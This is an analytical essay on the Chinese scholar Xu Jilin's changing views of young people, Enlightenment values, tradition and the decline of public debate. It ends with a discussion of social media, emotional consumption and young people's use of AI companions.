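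The discussion ended with a term Shao had cited from the same researchers, who called the young "nomads", free to move between identities. Zhang replied that they were settled, because algorithms showed them only what they already liked. Xu agreed with Zhou that people of every generation are nomads for a while. He contrasted Habermas, whose ideal of reasoned communication he called middle-aged, with the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who valued the rebellious side of the Enlightenment. Xu said the film had portrayed young people as sensible consumers and left out their wilfulness. He said his own students cared about material things, but cared more about the freedom to choose who they were.

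### "Redimensioning the Enlightenment"

Xu was less generous in 2021. In *How to 'Redimension the Enlightenment' When Dealing with Houlang Culture*, an interview with the journal *Shanghai Culture*, he called many young people "value nihilists", people who pursue one small goal after another without asking whether any of them is worthwhile. He divided living Chinese people into three groups. Those born in the 1950s and 1960s were the Enlightenment generation, whose motto was "I think, therefore I am". Those born in the 1970s and 1980s were transitional, and those born later were the true houlang, whose motto was "I want, therefore I am". He still used this three-part division in 2025.

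His best example came from a television debating show on which his colleague Liu Qing, a political theorist, said that people are an end and not merely a means. Xu's generation considered this the minimum of morality, but it was new to younger viewers, and it became one of the most searched phrases online that day. Xu said it had not occurred to them that they could use the idea against a boss who demanded overtime.

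Xu also revised his earlier argument that individuals cut off from family and tradition attach themselves emotionally to the nation and the state. The young people he now described were sincerely patriotic, and one had wept at the sight of the flag in Shanghai airport. But they kept the country's fate separate from their own, and were anxious about themselves even though they were confident about China. To meet their need for something higher, they turned to computer games and to celebrities, whose fan clubs Xu compared to religious fellowships.

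Xu blamed young people's upbringing more than their character. His generation had known a public space in the 1980s and believed that taking part could change things, but young people had never had one and usually responded to public questions with "What's the point?" Years of examinations had also taught them that every question has a standard answer, which they gave in public regardless of what they thought privately.

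Xu's remedy was "redimensioning the Enlightenment" (降维启蒙, *jiangwei qimeng*), a phrase he seems to have coined. *Jiangwei*, a term from data analysis, means reducing the number of dimensions. A researcher with a hundred measurements for each person may compress them into two or three numbers, so that people with similar measurements still have similar numbers. Xu wanted scholars to do something similar with the values of the Enlightenment, putting them into a simpler form that reaches people who spend much of their time on their phones.

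The comparison is loose, because reducing data nearly always loses information, and Xu insisted that the content of the Enlightenment should not shrink. He wanted scholars to change their attitude instead. Intellectuals of the old Enlightenment assumed there were three kinds of people: a few who see the truth first, a larger number whom they can teach, and the rest, who remain indifferent. They put themselves in the first group and felt superior. Xu, borrowing from the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, told intellectuals to examine their pride in their intellect and goodness, and then to talk with the young as equals, begin from young people's experience, and use stories and feeling as well as argument.

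His model was Luo Xiang, a professor of criminal law who became famous on Bilibili. Luo explains the law through stories and openly admits his failings, but he always returns to the idea that the law must serve human dignity. Xu also named Liu Qing for his television debates and Yan Feng, a literature professor at Fudan University who thinks highly of computer games, for his posts on Weibo, a microblogging service. He admired the physician Zhang Wenhong as an expert who spoke to the public in language it understood. But Xu opposed pandering, disliked the fashion for internet slang at graduation ceremonies, and wanted universities to keep a culture of their own. He thought the market would reward independence because scarce voices are always in demand.

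Ownby had no better idea but was not optimistic, having spent many hours lecturing to students who were checking Facebook. He agreed that people enjoy thinking, but doubted that he and Xu would be the ones to teach them. Xu himself attributes young people's silence to a lack of public space and to schools that punish independent answers. If he is right, a humbler professor would remove neither cause. Xu's examples prove that a scholar can win a large audience, but not that the audience has begun to reason about public affairs.

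### The tradition that still lives

Xu tried some of this advice himself. *The Pulse of China: Fifty Lectures on Traditional Culture* appeared in March 2021, and at least some of the lectures were available on Dedao's app. He gave the chapters catchy titles, a habit he picked up writing for an online opinion site. He also opened a Bilibili account to promote the book, although he felt very distant from the people he met there.

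In the interview about the book translated as *Getting a Hold on Tradition*, Xu limits "traditional culture" to whatever still influences people today. He wants to give readers a map of it so that they can get a hold on their tradition, "rather than our tradition getting a hold on us". He considers some of this tradition harmful. He argues in the book, in a passage he summarised for *Shanghai Culture*, that China has been a "mobile hierarchical society" since ancient times. People can rise, but the ranks remain, so those in the middle flatter their superiors and bully those beneath them. Xu sees the same pattern in the contest for university places.

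Xu calls knowledge of tradition "useless, but good", a phrase from a story by the novelist Wang Xiaobo. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished reasoning about means from reasoning about values, and Xu thinks history and philosophy serve the second. They help a person decide what is worth doing, though they will not solve a practical problem. He gave the same answer to students who asked what the point was.

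Xu decides what to keep from tradition by using the philosopher Feng Youlan's "abstract inheritance", the view that an idea can be separated from the society that produced it and given a new meaning. He applies this to the old rule that subjects must obey their king, sons their father and wives their husband. In his version, the state must love the people and the people must be loyal to the state, and each duty depends on the other being met. When the interviewer asked whether this was still tradition, Xu compared it to a ship that remains the same ship while its parts are replaced. His example makes loyalty conditional, as a liberal would want, but it omits sons and wives. It also leaves open who may judge whether the state has met its duty, the same gap that weakened Wang Shaoguang's "responsive democracy".

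Other themes in the book fit his liberalism more easily. Xu says that thinkers in all the main ancient schools except the Legalists, who cared only about the state, felt responsible for the whole world. He also argues that China, India and the West faced the same basic questions about how people should live together and what lies beyond them, so they have something to discuss. Both points continue his argument that values do not belong to one nation.

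Xu's liberalism is clearest in his views on ritual. Around the annual meeting of China's legislature in 2021, some members suggested setting up a coming-of-age festival on an ancient model, or replacing the handshake with the traditional greeting of clasped hands. Xu did not mind the greeting but objected to imposing it by law. He said that law carries the will of the state, whereas rituals are voluntary and grow out of repeated dealings between people. In his view, China had plenty of laws but lacked customs that people accepted because they seemed reasonable. He was arguing for "small government, big society" in Confucian terms, which let him defend traditional culture while opposing official management of it.

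Xu had more difficulty with the family. He relies on his friend, the anthropologist Yan Yunxiang, who found that young people from the countryside had been breaking away from their families until the early 2000s but had since been returning to them. Graduates in Beijing or Shanghai need their parents' savings for a flat and their help with a baby, and later have to look after them. Xu adds a cultural explanation. He says that Chinese people, who have no God to whom the child finally belongs, find the meaning of their lives in their family line, and that parents hope their children will achieve what they could not. He admits that children feel this as pressure, but calls it "neither good nor bad".

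Freya Ge, who translated both the interview and the 2020 discussion, disagreed. She was a school student in Shanghai when she began working with Ownby, and for her and her friends "traditional Chinese culture" still meant filial piety and living up to their parents' expectations. She saw value in tradition but wanted to choose from it herself rather than have someone else package it for her. Xu's method allows for such choices, since he had made several himself. But a professor of 64 could treat the family as a cultural fact more easily than a girl still living under its expectations.

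## Social media, the loss of public debate and artificial intelligence, 2022 to 2026

In 2021 Xu described young people who worried about their own lives but were confident about China. By January 2025 he believed they had lost that confidence. He explained why in a long interview that the Tencent Research Institute, part of the internet company Tencent, published on 22 January. Censors soon took it down, but Sinification published excerpts in English.

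The occasion was Xu's new book, *前浪后浪* ("Waves of the Past and Future"), which follows modern Chinese thinkers through the upheavals of their times and compares their troubles with those of Chinese people now under 35. The title pairs the "rear waves" of the 2020 Bilibili film with "front waves". Xu said the film had made him think harder about generations, but he now thought it had portrayed the wrong one. In his view, its cheerful young people were those born in the 1980s, the last to benefit fully from China's growth. He said those born in the 1990s had watched it with disdain because they were struggling to find work, buy a home or go abroad.

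According to Reading the China Dream's *Xu Jilin on Chinese Young People and Grand Narratives* (2025), Xu talked less about the book than about Chinese society and intellectual life, which he saw as quite bleak.

### After the polis

Xu said that people born in the 1990s and 2000s had completely abandoned grand narratives, the large stories, such as the nation's rise or the revolution, that give individual lives their meaning. Those born in the 1950s and 1960s, he said, had grown up with the "red culture" of the revolution and still needed a cause larger than themselves, even a utopian one. He admitted that around 2000 he had mistaken those born in the 1970s and 1980s for a new kind of Chinese person.

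Xu also criticized his own generation. He recalled that during the stock market boom of the 1990s, a well-known liberal urged his friends to buy shares to "raise funds for the revolution". Xu considered this hypocrisy typical of people who could not admit to wanting money for themselves. He thought young people were at least frank about their interests.

Xu drew his main comparison from a study trip to Greece in October 2024. For Aristotle, human beings were political animals, whose lives had meaning only within the city-state, or polis. When the city-states declined, the Epicureans taught people to live for their own happiness, and the Cynics withdrew even further. Xu likened the Cynics to young Chinese who "lie flat" (躺平), refusing to compete and doing only what they must. His own contemporaries had never left the polis, in the sense that they still watched the state television news and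 argued in group chats about the war in Ukraine and the American elections.

Xu saw a historical pattern in this. While a state rises, its people expect to share in its success and feel that their fate depends on the state's. Once it begins to decline, they look after themselves, as many Chinese did in the third and fourth centuries, when Taoism offered a way to live through the chaos. He compared the present to a great ship about to sink, whose passengers had each grabbed a lifebuoy and swum off alone.

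Decline cannot be the whole explanation, though. Xu himself said in 2021 that young people were already keeping the country's fate separate from their own while they were still confident about China. He also told his interviewers that the same withdrawal had appeared in Japan and the United States. He fitted these countries into his theory by saying that a new era of disorder was beginning, which he expected to last. But a worldwide cycle explains little about China in particular.

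Young people have also not left politics as completely as the comparison with Epicurus implies. Xu said that they cared about feminism and the MeToo movement, the rights of migrant workers, and the environment, but he called this a narrow understanding of politics. Yet a student who supports the cause of migrant workers is hardly living for her own pleasure, and Xu observed that young people ignore the large subjects because they cannot change them. When citizens have so little say in national affairs, ignoring those subjects may be good judgement rather than indifference.

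Sinification's editor, who signs as Thomas, admired Xu's perceptiveness but advised caution about the evidence. Thomas had not read the book, but he assumed that Xu relied mainly on anecdotes and personal experience, because researchers in China find it hard to run national surveys on even mildly sensitive subjects. The interview supports that assumption, since Xu illustrated his points with a film, a television series and things he had noticed. His claims also conflict with the many reports of rising Chinese nationalism, and a Shanghai professor's impressions cannot settle the disagreement. Xu himself said elsewhere in the interview that the spread and fragmentation of online media had divided people of the same age, especially between the cities and the countryside, into different worlds of information and even ideology. If so, a single description is unlikely to fit everyone born after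 1990.

### A debt to the young

Xu had become more sympathetic to the people he was describing. In 2021 he had called many of them "value nihilists" and blamed their schooling. In 2025 he put much of the blame on his own generation, which had driven up house prices so fast that it used up several decades of gains in one, and had left industry with far more capacity than it needed. "We ate the good apples that should have been theirs," he said, and called this a kind of original sin.

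This brought him closer to the philosopher Zhou Lian, who had put politics and money before culture in the 2020 discussion that Xu moderated. Xu's explanation of young people's outlook now began with jobs and housing. He thought individuals could do little to help and that the remedy required national policy. He saw the demand for psychological counselling and comforting stories as a sign of how badly young people needed support. He also declined to judge them by their elders' values, since young people were better at adapting to change and would inherit the country anyway.

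### Influencers and "unemployed" intellectuals

In the second part of the interview, Xu discussed intellectuals like himself. He said that from about 1980 to 2010 China had a thriving public sphere, meaning the newspapers, journals, forums and websites where citizens argue openly about public affairs. He attributed its disappearance to "external factors" and the widening divisions among intellectuals. In his introduction to this part of the translation, Ownby wrote more directly of political pressure.

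The dates are hard to reconcile with Xu's earlier writing. In *啟蒙的自我瓦解*, his 2005 essay on the break-up of the Enlightenment camp, he said that by the end of the 1990s rival groups had divided up the public space and a unified intellectual world no longer existed. Both statements can be true if intellectuals first lost their unity and later lost the chance to argue in public. But then the divisions had existed for a decade or more before the public sphere closed, and they had filled the journals with argument. This suggests that the "external factors" mattered more than the divisions.

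Public debate also closed down gradually. Xu published his attack on statism in 2011 and his fullest essay on the new tianxia in 2015. Consensus Net (共识网), a website for political and intellectual debate, did not shut down until October 2016, after two weeks of what it called a "system upgrade".

Xu also complained about social media. In Ownby's summary, influencers have replaced intellectuals as leaders of opinion because they have charisma and a gift for phrases, whether or not they can construct an argument. Ideas spread according to how many clicks they get, and seeking the truth gives a writer no advantage. Ownby adds that social media has divided public attention in much the same way everywhere, so Chinese politics cannot be the only cause.

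Xu had been more hopeful about these platforms four years earlier, when he proposed "redimensioning the Enlightenment" and trusted the market to reward independent voices. By 2025 he thought the market rewarded whatever drew traffic. The success of Luo Xiang, the law professor Xu had held up as a model, is consistent with this later view because Luo is also a gifted performer. A scholar with equally good arguments but a dull manner would not have Luo's audience.

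Xu still distinguished the many people in China who do intellectual work from "true intellectuals", who think independently, resist conformity and state their judgements in public. By that standard, losing the public sphere removes one of the conditions for being an intellectual, as well as reducing an intellectual's influence. Xu said he felt "unemployed". For thirty years he had studied other people's ideas and replied to them, and now there were fewer to reply to. Trends in Chinese thought had also become harder to follow, because most of the discussions worth hearing happened in small private groups.

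### Hope in private circles

Xu also found hope in those groups. In *Xu Jilin on China's Intellectuals and the Rise of the Private Sphere*, Thomas opens the translation with Xu's statement that hope for China's future lay "primarily in its private sphere". Xu had in mind group chats, independent bookshops and "academic bars", where people meet over drinks to hear and discuss scholarly talks. He thought foreign scholars missed this side of Chinese life. Drawing on a poem by Mao Zedong, he said they noticed the "chill waves" in the sky but not the earth's warm breath below. Ownby reads the chill waves as an oblique criticism of the present government, in words that a censor could hardly call disloyal.

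By 2010 Xu had given up on his contemporaries and was counting on the next generation to restore a common debate. He now believed that this generation had stopped caring about common affairs, so he had to look for hope elsewhere. He quoted a friend's motto, "Have grand ideals, but do small things." The young people in his interview already pursued small things, but he thought they lacked ideals to connect them.

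Private circles can keep ideas alive and train people to argue, but they do little to correct the factional habits that Xu used to criticise in Chinese intellectuals. In a journal or an open forum, a writer has to face replies from strangers in other camps, whereas people choose whom to invite to a group chat and may never meet a good opponent there. Their ideas also reach few others, and the authorities can still close a chat group or a bookshop.

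Ownby wondered whether the interview might be Xu's "swan song", but expected him to go on writing.

### Emotional satisfaction and chatting with AI

Xu's hope in small communities is in tension with what he said about young people's private lives. He distinguished deep feeling (情感, *qinggan*), which lasts and creates obligations, from passing emotion (情绪, *qingxu*), which depends on the moment. The fashionable phrase "emotional value" (情绪价值) refers only to passing emotion. He said young people looked for it in a *dazi* (搭子), a companion for a single purpose such as eating, chatting or sex, and moved on when the companion no longer supplied it. They felt insecure and so would not invest much of themselves in any one person, a caution he compared to keeping savings in a bank.

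This protected them from being badly hurt, but Xu thought it left them bored. Each satisfaction faded quickly, and no larger purpose connected them. Technology had multiplied the opportunities for such satisfaction. He named virtual reality, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds where people meet as digital figures), the culture of animation, comics and games, and even pets as sources of superficial emotional satisfaction.

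The interviewers then mentioned a report that young Chinese were having less sex than earlier generations, and asked whether desire was dying, as the philosopher Byung-Chul Han had suggested. Xu thought desire was as strong as ever but had found more outlets. Same-sex relationships had become more visible, and many people could now meet such needs through pets, animation, games or "chatting with AI". He thought this had made love between men and women less necessary.

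Searches turned up no essay or talk by Xu devoted to AI, although one may exist. His remark of January 2025 is about why people turn to AI. It implies no view of what machines can do or how governments should regulate them.

Pets are an odd item in Xu's list of shallow pleasures, because an owner may look after a dog for fifteen years, which involves lasting attachment and obligation. Xu seems to have grouped these things by what they replace and then assumed they were all equally superficial. Talking to an AI system may indeed require little of the user, but he offered no evidence on whether people become deeply attached to one.

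Some later evidence comes from Hu and Hao (2026), two sociologists at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, who wrote about young people's social lives in the *China Youth Daily* in May 2026. Some interviewees took private troubles to AI when they were embarrassed to discuss them with others or felt under social pressure. They valued its calm, neutral answers and used it as a psychologist or a "tree hole", a Chinese expression for a safe place to tell secrets. Most interviewees, however, treated AI as a cheap and undemanding aid to social life that could not fully replace human friendship. Hu and Hao also found that young people still valued trust, companionship and the physical presence of others.

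These findings support Xu's observation that people use AI for comfort, but count against his view that a generation has given up deep ties. The research dealt with social contact in general, so it did not test his claim about sexual desire. Interviewees may also understate their reliance on AI, and the Communist Youth League, which commissioned the project, would probably welcome the finding that young people still prefer each other to AI.

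Xu attributed the demand for easy emotional satisfaction to insecurity and the loss of larger purposes. The sociologist Shen Yifei (2026), in *情感经济的理论谱系与中国语境* ("The theoretical lineage of the emotional economy and the Chinese context"), pays more attention to the supply. By then companies were selling AI companions and virtual lovers, and customers could pay by the minute for a person to chat with. These businesses sell the feeling of being understood, which used to be a by-product of buying something else. Shen warns that writers use "emotional economy" both too broadly and too narrowly, and proposes reserving it for cases in which institutions, markets and platforms turn feelings into a resource they can exchange or accumulate.

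Shen's study fills a gap in Xu's account, though neither study was a reply to him. Xu blamed the pursuit of clicks for the loss of public debate, but he attributed young people's emotional lives mostly to their own caution. A company that sells companionship by the minute profits when the satisfaction wears off and the customer comes back. Some of the restlessness Xu noticed in the young may therefore come from the products companies sell them.
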